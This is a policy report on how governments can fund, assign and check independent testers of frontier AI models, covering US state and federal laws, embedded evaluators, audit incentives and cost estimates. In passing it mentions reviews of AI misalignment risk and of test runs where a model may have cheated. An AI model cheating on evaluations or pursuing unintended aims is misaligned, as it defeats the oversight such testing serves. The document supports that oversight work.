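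DSIT's experience with Avella shows how long a handover can take. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) gave the company a three-month contract worth £98,736 to teach cyber security skills to a permanent employee. The value later rose to £164,560, according to the tender database Stotles, and DSIT justified keeping Avella by citing the technical difficulties of changing suppliers. The increase is exactly two more months at the original monthly price, so DSIT probably extended the contract. In July 2026, DSIT (2026) awarded Avella another £47,300. These awards may have covered different work, and the 2025 notice does not mention the institute. Still, repeated direct awards for continuity are a reason to ask whether the government has learned to do the work itself.

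The government would discover this sooner if, before the final payment, two of its testers who had not worked on the project ran part of the test using only the supplier's documents. They should get similar results and be able to explain any differences. On an £80,000 contract, the government might hold back £12,000 until they succeed. It should schedule the exercise several weeks before the contract ends, while the supplier's engineers are still available to correct the instructions.

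## Testers paid by developers, and how government can check them

Government budgets for AI testing contracts are small. A government can avoid most of the cost by having developers pay private testers, whom it then licenses or supervises. Several American states and members of Congress favour this approach, and the leading developers have voluntarily promised to do some of this. But a tester whose customer wants a good result has a reason to provide one. In other industries this has sometimes made the tests nearly worthless, though one experiment suggests that government can fix much of the problem by choosing the testers and repeating some of their work.

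### Three state laws

Illinois is the only state that makes AI developers hire an outside auditor, under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The requirement covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, each must pay for a yearly audit and publish a redacted copy of the report. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

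The developer chooses the auditor, who needs no state licence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (the text before final passage), requires the auditor to be competent, bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. Auditors can see whatever they reasonably need, but the developer can make them read the material on its premises without taking notes. Before officials see the report, the developer can redact it to protect trade secrets or security.

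The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which largely means publishing a safety framework and following it. The audit doesn't have to include testing a model, and it might reveal little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, which makes it hard for an auditor to find that a developer broke a commitment. The scores cover what developers had written by 2025, not what they did, and the Illinois law lists topics that every framework must address. But each developer still sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

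California has done the reverse. Under SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, the state will designate some private auditors as IVOs, but no developer has to hire one. According to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them, for instance over a conflict of interest, a misleading report or a lapse in cybersecurity. An IVO may charge a reasonable market rate to the developer it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Kalkar and colleagues add that a companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

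Connecticut's pilot gives developers a clearer reason to volunteer. The governor signed it into law on 2 June 2026 (LegiScan, *CT HB05222*, 2026). The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs for the pilot, which runs from October 2027 to March 2031, according to the state legislature's research office (OLR, 2026). If someone sues over an injury or property damage caused by a verified model, the verification can be used as evidence, provided it covered that kind of harm. It cannot be used against the state.

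Each applicant to the Connecticut pilot proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the measurements and targets, for the government to approve. The department therefore needs people who can tell a strict target from a lenient one. The campaign group Fathom, by contrast, promotes IVOs as a system in which "government sets the safety outcomes" and licensed experts verify them. The department can revoke an approval if a verified model causes the harm that the tester was supposed to assess and the tester's methods were at fault. This does little about rare dangers, because a poor tester could work for years before an accident exposed it. The state also has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only fifteen months after it begins.

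### Who would test under the federal proposals

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ mainly in who would test models and what a developer would need before releasing one.

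| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would test | Rules for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | IVOs | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | IVOs | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with tests before internal use as well as release |

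The first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), had more detail on the testers. Kalkar and colleagues report that it required an IVO assessment every six months. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, the threshold was revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years. The Commerce Department would license the IVOs, and GAO would review every year whether they were independent and whether there were enough of them.

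A shortage of licensed testers could keep new companies out as effectively as a ban. The newsletter compares it to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. The bill limited this risk by applying the IVO requirement only to the largest developers, and the yearly GAO review would have given Congress some warning of a shortage. Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers mandatory government review and has said third-party audits alone are not enough.

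Government evaluators inside the companies would need a much larger budget than the American testing center has. Two cyber testers, two biologists and two chemists at each of six developers would make a team of 36. At the $250,000 a year assumed earlier for a specialist, the team would cost $9 million a year, almost all of the center's $10 million budget. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That would easily cover the team, though Congress often appropriates less than it authorises. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which leaves some time to hire.

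The two bills that rely on IVOs would still require government specialists, though fewer. Under the MONITOR Act, for example, officials deciding whether to approve a model would need someone to explain what an IVO's report did and did not establish.

### Evaluators inside the developers

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place evaluators inside their companies. These evaluators would have "employee-like" privileges and see models before release. Anthropic announced on 18 September that its partner would be the consulting firm Accenture. By mid-October, Reuters was reporting a dispute over which findings the public would see, and Kalkar and colleagues think this dispute already threatens the evaluators' independence. They also criticise Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" as vague.

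Six companies made a broader promise to the White House on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Four weeks is very little time to find a qualified auditor in such a small market, let alone check the auditor for conflicts of interest.

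An embedded evaluator can talk to staff, read the logs and follow a model through training, and so learn things that a contractor with two weeks' access to a finished model would miss. But the developer controls this access. Adan and colleagues counted the resources for an evaluation as the evaluator's own only if a provider could not withdraw them at will. An embedded evaluator whose access the developer can cancel fails this condition, and may hesitate to write a report that would give the developer a reason to cancel it.

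Working side by side also affects judgement. Kalkar and colleagues cite research showing that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which AI risks matter. They want to bar IVOs from selling advice to the companies they assess, much as American law restricts what financial auditors can sell to their clients. This would constrain consulting firms, which normally make their money from advice.

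A government could make these arrangements more useful without paying for them. It could require developers to guarantee evaluators access for a fixed term, and require evaluators to send each finding to a regulator and the developer at the same time. Officials would then have the finding even if a dispute over publication delayed its release to the public.

### What an outside reviewer can establish

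In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report that dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, a reason that will weaken as they improve. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training.

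The developer may have legitimate reasons to leave cases where the monitoring failed out of the public version of the full report, but a regulator that never sees those cases could easily reach the wrong conclusion. Illinois takes this risk by letting the developer redact the audit report before officials see it.

These limits fit the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues define for audits of developers. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and the second requires auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues think the top two are not yet feasible. A government licence should therefore not imply that a licensed tester can certify a model as safe. Kalkar and colleagues sensibly want testers to be able to report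 "insufficient evidence", so that a developer cannot pass by withholding information.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on testers paid by the companies they test comes from pollution audits in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat. Many industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

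The researchers worked with the regulator and divided 473 plants at random. They left 240 under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to pay for proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
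- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but back-checks showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests deliberate misreporting, because honest mistakes would also have produced many readings above it.

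Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at plants in the new one. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the false reports, and that the regulator did not need to find more honest auditors.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The better reports led to this reduction because the regulator acted on them. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

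Most of the changes were introduced together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. It also covers only one industry regulator in one state. Still, because it assigned plants at random, it is much better evidence than the comparisons between industries that support most advice on AI audits.

### Which features suit AI testing

Central payment should transfer well to AI testing. A government can easily collect fees from six large developers, and those fees can be high enough to cover thorough work. The fund that pays the testers needs legal power to charge developers, because a developer that can stop paying still has influence over the tester.

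Random assignment is harder with few testers. A random draw works as it did in Gujarat if, say, eight firms can run chemistry question sets. But if only two firms can run a biological uplift study and one of them helped build the model's safeguards, only one eligible tester is left. Government should then appoint that tester itself, which still prevents the developer from choosing the more lenient of the two. It could also ask an allied government's institute to take part.

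Back-checks may be easier for some AI tests than for factory smoke. A factory may be burning different fuel when an engineer returns, but a government tester can give the same questions to the same model if the developer has kept that version available. The scores will vary a little between runs, so the agency should decide beforehand how large a difference needs explaining. Expert red-teaming is harder to check because two good teams can find different weaknesses. A back-check can still show whether the first team missed something obvious or stopped early.

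The bonus for accuracy is suitable only where a tester's results can be compared with a correct answer. An agency could use it for question sets, but not for most red-teaming.

Gujarat also had a numerical limit for each pollutant, which made it easy to define a false report of compliance. AI has few such limits. If a developer's framework promises only to keep risks "acceptable", an honest auditor and a lenient one could write the same report. A government that wants the Gujarat method to work should specify what testers must measure, even if it isn't ready to decide which results are acceptable.

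### The Building Research Establishment and Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, spread through combustible cladding and insulation on the outside walls and killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024) examined why such materials were on the market, and severely criticised the Building Research Establishment (BRE), which tested many of them. The BRE was a government laboratory until it was privatised in 1997, and manufacturers paid it for fire tests.

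The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that much of the Building Research Establishment's (BRE's) work on the fire safety of external walls lacked scientific rigour and proper oversight, and that the BRE sometimes put keeping customers ahead of public safety. In 2014 the manufacturer Celotex tested a wall containing its insulation, with fire-resistant boards placed where they helped it pass. The test report left out the boards, and the inquiry concluded that the BRE was complicit in the omission. Celotex then sold the insulation for tall buildings, and builders used it on Grenfell Tower.

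Another manufacturer, Kingspan, relied for years on a 2005 test even after changing its product. An AI developer could similarly cite a test of an earlier model, so every report should identify the exact version tested. Kalkar and colleagues would require testers to reassess a model after each update.

Privatisation is only part of the explanation. The inquiry traced the BRE's poor work back to 1991, when the government still owned it. In 2001 the BRE ran a test for the government in which cladding of the type later used at Grenfell burned violently, but the government neither published the result nor tightened its guidance. The inquiry also found weaknesses in the national body that accredited testing and certification organisations.

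The BRE had a strong reputation, experienced staff and accreditation, yet nobody noticed the missing boards in time. Someone comparing the test rig with the report could have found them. For AI, a government tester could do the equivalent by comparing the records of the runs with the final report.

### Who pays and who chooses

Governments often treat payment and choice of tester as one decision, but they can separate them. The table shows the usual combinations.

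| Who pays | Who usually chooses the tester | Cost to taxpayers | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pays its own tester | The developer | Supervision only | The tester writes soft reports to keep the client |
| Developers pay a compulsory levy into a pooled fund | The fund's administrator | Little or none, if the levy covers supervision | Developers jointly press for a lower levy or easier tests |
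| Taxpayers | Government | The whole cost | Budget cuts leave models untested |

Kalkar and colleagues use credit ratings to show the danger in the first row. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The California and Illinois laws forbid payment that depends on the result, but they don't stop a developer from hiring a different tester the next year.

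British financial regulation offers a simple alternative. The Financial Conduct Authority can order a "skilled person" review of a firm and appoint the reviewer, and the firm pays. Because there are so few frontier developers, an AI regulator could use the same method without setting up a fund. But each tester would still have to collect its fee from the company it had just criticised, and the company could delay payment or dispute the bill.

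A pooled fund removes this problem. Publicly traded American companies already pay compulsory fees for the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid for government reviews of their products since 1992. In the AI fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose, one body would license the testers, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them. A developer could object to a tester that had a conflict of interest or lacked skills, but could not choose the replacement. The fund would also hold a reserve for repeat tests that neither the developer nor the original tester could veto.

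Voluntary funds are less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on its platforms. The trust gives Meta less control over the money, but the board still depends on Meta to replenish it.

Tax funding means testers don't rely on developers for money, but it leaves them dependent on politicians. It is probably best for tests that involve classified information, because a private fund administrator could not easily assign them. For other tests, a levy on developers seems more reliable, and also fairer because developers profit from the models that create the risk. Illinois has taken a small step toward a levy by letting its agency charge large developers for the cost of administering the Act, although each developer still hires its own auditor.

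### How often government should repeat a test

The best payment design can greatly reduce the amount of checking needed. Suppose a tester earns £60,000 a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the client for five years, so the client is worth £300,000. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, it costs the tester £120,000 on average. Careless testing saves £20,000. A lenient, careless report is therefore worth £140,000 more to the tester than a critical, careful one.

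Now suppose the tester would lose £700,000 in future profit if it lost its licence, and that a repeat test exposes a poor report 60% of the time. To make honest work pay, the government has to repeat at least this share of the tests:

gain from a poor report ÷ (loss from losing the licence × chance that government revokes it × chance that a repeat exposes the report)

If the government always revokes the licence of a tester it catches, it has to repeat a third of the tests, which is £140,000 ÷ (£700,000 × 1 × 0.6). If a fund assigns the tester, the developer can no longer reward a soft report with more work, and the gain falls to £20,000. The table also shows the results if the government revokes the licence only one time in four.

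| Who chooses the tester | Government always revokes | Government revokes one time in four |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 33% of tests | Repeating every test would not be enough |
| The fund | 5% of tests | 19% of tests |

The right-hand column is probably more realistic when there are few testers. A regulator that has licensed only one biology tester will hesitate to shut it down, as the Lords committee feared about the dominant forensic laboratory. Milder penalties are more credible in that case. Kalkar and colleagues suggest making a tester redo poor work at its own expense, and pausing its new assignments if the problems are serious. The regulator can also withdraw a tester's licence for one type of test and let it continue the others.

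The calculation leaves out professional pride and reputation, which keep many testers honest without any checks. It also assumes the tester has no other business with the developer. If the developer also pays the tester £100,000 a year to license its questions, a central fund removes only part of the pressure.

### Planted faults and rotation

Government staff who repeat a private tester's tests may miss the same weakness the tester missed. To avoid this, the agency could have a developer supply a model version with certain safeguards deliberately weakened. The agency would then know what the tester should find and could check whether the tester reports it. Forensic laboratories test their staff's skills in a similar way. Kalkar and colleagues recommend mixing such tests into evaluators' routine work where feasible, so that evaluators do not know which cases are real.

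Suppose a version contains five planted faults, and the tester passes by finding at least four. If a thorough tester finds each fault 90% of the time and a careless one 30% of the time, about 92% of thorough testers will pass but only 3% of careless ones, assuming the chances are independent. Keeping the faults secret will be difficult, because some of the developer's staff have to know about them and could warn a tester they like. The agency can reduce this risk by planting the faults itself in a downloadable model, although a tester may realise that this isn't a new frontier model.

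Rotation means giving a developer a different tester every few years. It prevents tester and developer from becoming too comfortable with each other, and a new tester may notice what the old one missed. But each new tester has to learn the developer's systems from scratch, and if only two firms can do the work, they will take turns and each will have a reason to overlook the other's mistakes. Rotation is therefore most useful for standard question sets, which have several suppliers, and cannot replace repeat tests for biology or expert red-teaming.

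### How many government testers the checks need

No source gives a staffing figure for these checks, so this estimate is rough. Suppose six developers each release four models a year, and each model needs one cyber, one biological and one chemical test, for a total of 72 tests a year. The hours below are invented, except for the 400 hours per full test assumed earlier.

| Task | Number a year | Hours each | Total hours |
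|---|---|---|---|
| Read the records of a test and compare them with the report | 72 | 30 | 2,160 |
| Repeat part of a test | 15 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Repeat a whole test | 3 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Prepare planted faults and assess the result | 6 | 150 | 900 |
| Total | | | 5,760 |

Six testers, two in each speciality, could do this in 960 hours each. Each would get 600 hours of practical work a year from the last three tasks, which is the amount assumed earlier to keep a tester competent. The agency would repeat all or part of 18 tests, or 25%, compared with 19% in the example with a fund and a hesitant regulator. But a partial repeat will expose fewer poor reports than a full one, so the effective margin is less than six percentage points.

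The estimate depends heavily on the number of models and on how much reading each test requires. Agent tests can produce very long records. If reading them took 100 hours instead of 30, the total would rise to 10,800 hours, and the agency would need about eleven testers working the same 960 hours each. Software could search the records for unusual runs, but a person would still have to check a sample of the runs it had not flagged. The agency would also need lawyers and administrators to handle licences, conflicts of interest and appeals.

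If six government testers cost £150,000 each and computing for the repeats costs £240,000, the checks would cost £1.14 million a year. At £80,000 each, the 72 private tests would cost £5.76 million. A levy covering both would be £6.9 million, or £1.15 million for each of the six developers if they paid equal shares. This is a small sum for companies of their size, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The government testers would also need access to the same model versions as the private testers. California's law does not give them this access, and the audit provisions in Illinois's engrossed bill give it only to the auditor.

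## Dividing one year's tests, and knowing when to change the division

An official planning a whole year has to make these choices together, within one budget. The following example returns to the invented agency whose team costs £2 million a year and can run 20 tests at an extra £30,000 each, while a private test costs £90,000 including monitoring. The agency wants 40 tests this year:

- 8 that need classified knowledge;
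- 12 that need deep access to a model before its release date;
- 12 repeatable tests, such as standard question sets;
- 8 studies with human participants.

### Three ways to divide 40 tests

Under the mixed division, the team runs the classified and deep-access tests, and the agency buys the other 20. The agency could instead double the team and run everything itself, or close the team and buy every unclassified test.

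| Division | Government team | Private tests | Total | Tests undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | £2.6 million | £1.8 million | £4.4 million | None |
| All in-house, with a doubled team | £5.2 million | None | £5.2 million | None |
| No team | None | £2.88 million | £2.88 million | 8 classified tests |

The mixed division costs £1.52 million more than having no team. The team costs £2 million plus £240,000 for the eight classified tests, but it runs the 12 deep-access tests for £720,000 less than private testers would charge. If the classified tests were the only benefit, each would cost £190,000, about twice the price of a private test. The official could ask the security agencies that want these tests whether they would pay that much.

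Having no team would probably cost more than the table shows. The private price includes £10,000 a test for monitoring, or £320,000 in total, but the agency would have no testers to do the monitoring. That money would pay for about two specialists, who would struggle to cover cyber, biological and chemical tests between them. Developers might also refuse to give contractors deep access, which would leave 20 tests undone instead of eight.

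Doing everything in-house would cost £5.2 million if the agency had to double all of its fixed costs. If the larger team could share £800,000 worth of existing secure rooms and specialists, the total would fall to £4.4 million, the same as for the mixed division. The mixed division would still be easier to carry out, because the agency would not have to find a second team within a year or learn to recruit hundreds of study participants.

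Its weakness is that the team has no spare time to repeat any of the private testers' work. If the team sets aside time for two repeat tests, the agency has to buy two more tests, and the total rises to £4.58 million. The two extra tests it buys would be deep-access tests, so a developer would have to agree to admit a private tester.

The yearly totals also don't show when tests will be needed. A team that runs 20 tests a year finishes one about every two and a half weeks. If two models arrive in the same month and each needs three deep-access tests, those six tests would take more than three months at the normal pace. The agency would have to postpone other tests, pay overtime or call on private testers who already have clearances.

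### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows the total cost, in millions of pounds, when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Mixed | All in-house | No team, 8 tests undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.40 | 5.20 | 2.88 |
| Private tests cost £60,000 | 3.80 | 5.20 | 1.92 |
| Private tests cost £140,000 | 5.40 | 5.20 | 4.48 |
| A cancelled release removes three tests | 4.13 | 5.11 | 2.61 |
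| The supplier of half the private tests closes, and replacements charge £130,000 | 4.80 | 5.20 | 3.52 |
| Automation lets the original team run all 40 tests | 3.20 | 3.20 | 2.88 |

Doubling the team becomes cheaper than the mixed division once private tests cost more than £130,000 each. They could cost that much, because monitoring and an overrun as large as the Navy's would raise an £80,000 bid to about £140,000. A higher private price also makes closing the team less attractive, since without the team the agency would buy 32 private tests instead of 20.

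When a developer cancels a release, the saving from the mixed division depends on how much private work the agency has already ordered. If the team has no other work to replace the three cancelled tests, the saving is only £90,000. If the team takes over three repeatable tests that the agency was about to buy, the saving is £270,000, as in the table. The agency should therefore order its repeatable tests in batches through the year.

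The table understates the harm when a supplier closes, because a replacement may need months to get clearances and access to models. In the mixed division, most of the affected tests can wait, but with no team, they could include deep-access tests of a model due for release in three weeks.

Automation has the largest effect. With it, the extra cost of keeping the team falls from £1.52 million to £320,000, or £40,000 for each classified test. Private testers can automate too, but while the government team has spare time, the agency should use private testers only if their price, including monitoring, falls below £30,000.

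The £3.2 million figure is optimistic, because automation does little to speed up studies of human participants. If the agency bought those eight studies and the team automated only the other 32 tests, the total would be £3.68 million. Automated methods may also need more computing. If that doubled the extra cost of each test to £60,000, running all 40 in-house would cost £4.4 million and the saving would disappear.

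### What real evaluations cost

The invented £30,000 is reasonable for a thorough set of agent tests. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that Sayash Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison with 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times, to see how consistent the agents are, would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model (about £27,000 at an assumed $1.30 to the pound).

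Costs vary widely around the average. One pass through GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, cost from $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 a pass. *EarlyEval* (2026) compares three recent frontier models on a benchmark of software problems that include images, and one pass with the most expensive model cost more than $2,200.

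Spending more on a test does not guarantee a better one. Hugging Face reports that on one set of web tasks, an agent that cost $1,577 to run succeeded 40% of the time, while another that cost $171 succeeded 42% of the time. An official comparing bids should ask which model settings and software each tester plans to use, and why.

These prices cover only running existing tests. Writing a new one can cost far more. METR (2026) puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Staff are expensive too. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, roughly twice the cost of the invented team. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR also receives free computing credits from developers, so even its full budget understates what its tests cost.

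The invented price is least realistic for human studies. Britain's £5 million contract for study participants works out at £83,000 to £125,000 per planned study, excluding design and analysis. Laboratory studies cost much more. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through biology tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use frontier models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

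METR puts the cost of that trial at $1.9 million, or about £1.46 million. If one of the eight studies in the example cost that much, the total for the mixed division would rise from £4.4 million to £5.77 million.

Governments could share such a study, because most of the cost is fixed and adding another model is fairly easy once the participants are in place. Developers could also contribute, but someone independent of them should then control the design and publish the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and the non-profit Sentinel Bio are funding a large laboratory study of this kind, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

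The main constraint may be people rather than money. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* argues that talented people are scarce, especially those who can organise a large trial. It also points out that rigorous studies do not fit commercial release schedules, and recommends running one every six months. An agency could follow this advice by planning its laboratory studies separately from its pre-release tests and using them to check whether its quicker tests are still good predictors.

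### Cheaper runs and harder judgements

Automation can make a test very cheap to run. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes an automatic test of a commercial chat agent in which one AI model plays the customer and another marks the conversations. A full run takes 12 minutes and costs $0.17, which the paper calculates is 6,272 times cheaper than having two people evaluate every conversation. The human cost is an estimate that assumes pay of $20 an hour, much less than a weapons specialist would cost, and the comparison does not show that the automatic marks are as trustworthy as human ones.

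Testers can also save money by asking fewer questions. Hugging Face cites research that cut the computing for a collection of fixed question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 with almost no change in how models ranked. For agent tests, the best reduction was only a factor of 2 to 3.5. Preserving the ranking helps a customer choose a model, but an official needs to know whether a particular model has crossed a threshold of danger, and a small sample of questions may be too imprecise for that.

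Checking the results takes much longer than running the test. METR measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the roughly 1,000 runs for one model should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Equipment breaks, some tasks need fixing, and several people review the runs in which the model may have cheated. Faster computers would save at most a day or so.

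Tests become less useful as models improve. In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its updated set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. When a model solves some of the hardest tasks, testers can no longer tell where its limit is. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a model whose estimated range ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks, and it has since had to write harder ones.

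Harder tasks are also expensive to run. The Decoder reports that METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each on a single task, which was to speed up the training of a small language model. One attempt could cost more than 5,000 average runs on the agent leaderboard. METR also had to estimate the cost of human work for comparison. It based this estimate on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's assessment, and the result was very uncertain.

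The laboratory trial is a reason not to rely on quick tests alone. Frontier models were beating experts on biology benchmarks, yet Hong and colleagues found that only 5.2% of people using the models completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect, and people with the models did get further through most of the steps. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. The AI Security Institute has said that how far quick tests can stand in for slower ones is an open scientific question.

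Suppose the invented team has ten people who each work 44 weeks a year, or 440 weeks between them. If each test takes 16 weeks of staff time to run and six to judge, the team can do 20 tests a year. If automation cuts the staff time for running a test to five weeks, the team can do 40, as in the £3.2 million case. But if the models then become harder to assess and judging takes 17 weeks, each test needs 22 weeks and the team can do only 20. An agency that had cancelled its private contracts in the meantime would be 20 tests short.

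A long investigation can still leave a lot of doubt. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of how much AI itself had contributed. Assessing a company's research is a bigger job than testing one model, but METR's 11 weeks were more than twice the 30 days that the American framework allows.

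### What to record and when to change

An agency should review the division every year, and sooner if an important supplier leaves. For each test, it needs to know:

- how much staff time went on running the test and how much on judging it;
- the final price or computing bill, including changes;
- how many runs failed, and why;
- how long the result took, and whether it arrived before the release;
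- whether anyone fixed a model or changed a decision because of it.

Failed runs can raise the cost considerably. If testers spend £30,000 on computing for a set of runs and have to discard 40% of them, a complete set of valid runs costs £50,000. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a study of engineering agents, recommends reporting the rules for invalid runs alongside any cost. It also kept three separate records: what the agent proposed, what the software did, and an independent recalculation of the result. The recalculation mattered because one summary measure put the electrical distortion at a few percent when the full recording showed about 41%. A safety agency could ask private testers for the same three records.

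The value of a test is harder to record. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) suggests asking how much of an improvement the test must have caused to justify its cost. A firm paid people $7,806 a month to rate its AI agent's work. In September 2026 it received an estimated 428 fewer support requests about interviews than it would have if their ratio to requests about technical problems had stayed the same. If each request cost $100, the ratings paid for themselves as long as they caused at least about 18% of that difference. Similarly, if officials think fixes to models prevented £10 million of harm last year, the extra £1.52 million for the mixed division was worthwhile as long as the team deserves credit for at least about 15% of that. Engineers who know how the fixes came about can judge this more easily than they can estimate a rate of return.

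The records may then point towards a change.

| Sign | Change to consider |
|---|---|
| Only one private tester still bids, or final prices exceed what the government would save by not doing the test | Move some of the work in-house |
| The agency has to renegotiate the contract for most new models | Move the work in-house, or pay for the tester's time |
| Repeat tests keep finding weaknesses that the private tester missed | Replace the tester, or move the work in-house if no other is better |
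| A test has stayed the same for a year and several suppliers can run it | Move it out if the team has more valuable work to do |
| Government testers miss release dates because of routine work | Move the routine work out |
| The government team does badly on planted faults | Bring in outside specialists while the team retrains |

British officials will soon have to consider some of these signs anyway. From 1 April 2027, under the UK government's *PPN 024* (2026), central government bodies should assess whether they could do a job themselves before they buy a service worth more than £1 million. At least four of the 14 British contracts described earlier were that large. But the rule exempts research that is rare, needs a large existing fieldwork network, or relies on someone outside government for its credibility. Officials could therefore exempt many human studies and independent evaluations.

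The UK government's *Insourcing and the Public Interest Test* (2026) explains how to do the assessment, which should take no more than two days for most services. The first step is to check whether the service suits government, for example because it is hard to define, changes often or has few suppliers. The second is to check whether the public body has the staff, equipment and budget to provide it. Demanding AI tests easily meet the first set of conditions, but public bodies often lack the staff, equipment or budget to run them.

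This guidance asks officials to avoid "undue emphasis on risks or barriers to insourcing" at this stage, so they should treat a favourable result as a reason to investigate further. It also counts a severe labour shortage as a reason to bring work in-house, but in AI testing, doing so may only move the shortage to the private testers.

### What bringing work back has required

The best-documented success is at the DVLA, the British agency that licenses drivers and vehicles. *Government outsourcing* (Sasse, Nickson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the agency brought its computing in-house and cut its net operating costs by £78 million, or 19%, in two years while improving its services. It built four services for less than £5 million, after a supplier had quoted £26 million for two of them. Its staff costs rose by about £11.8 million. Officials had spent around a year persuading ministers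 and colleagues that the agency could run its own systems.

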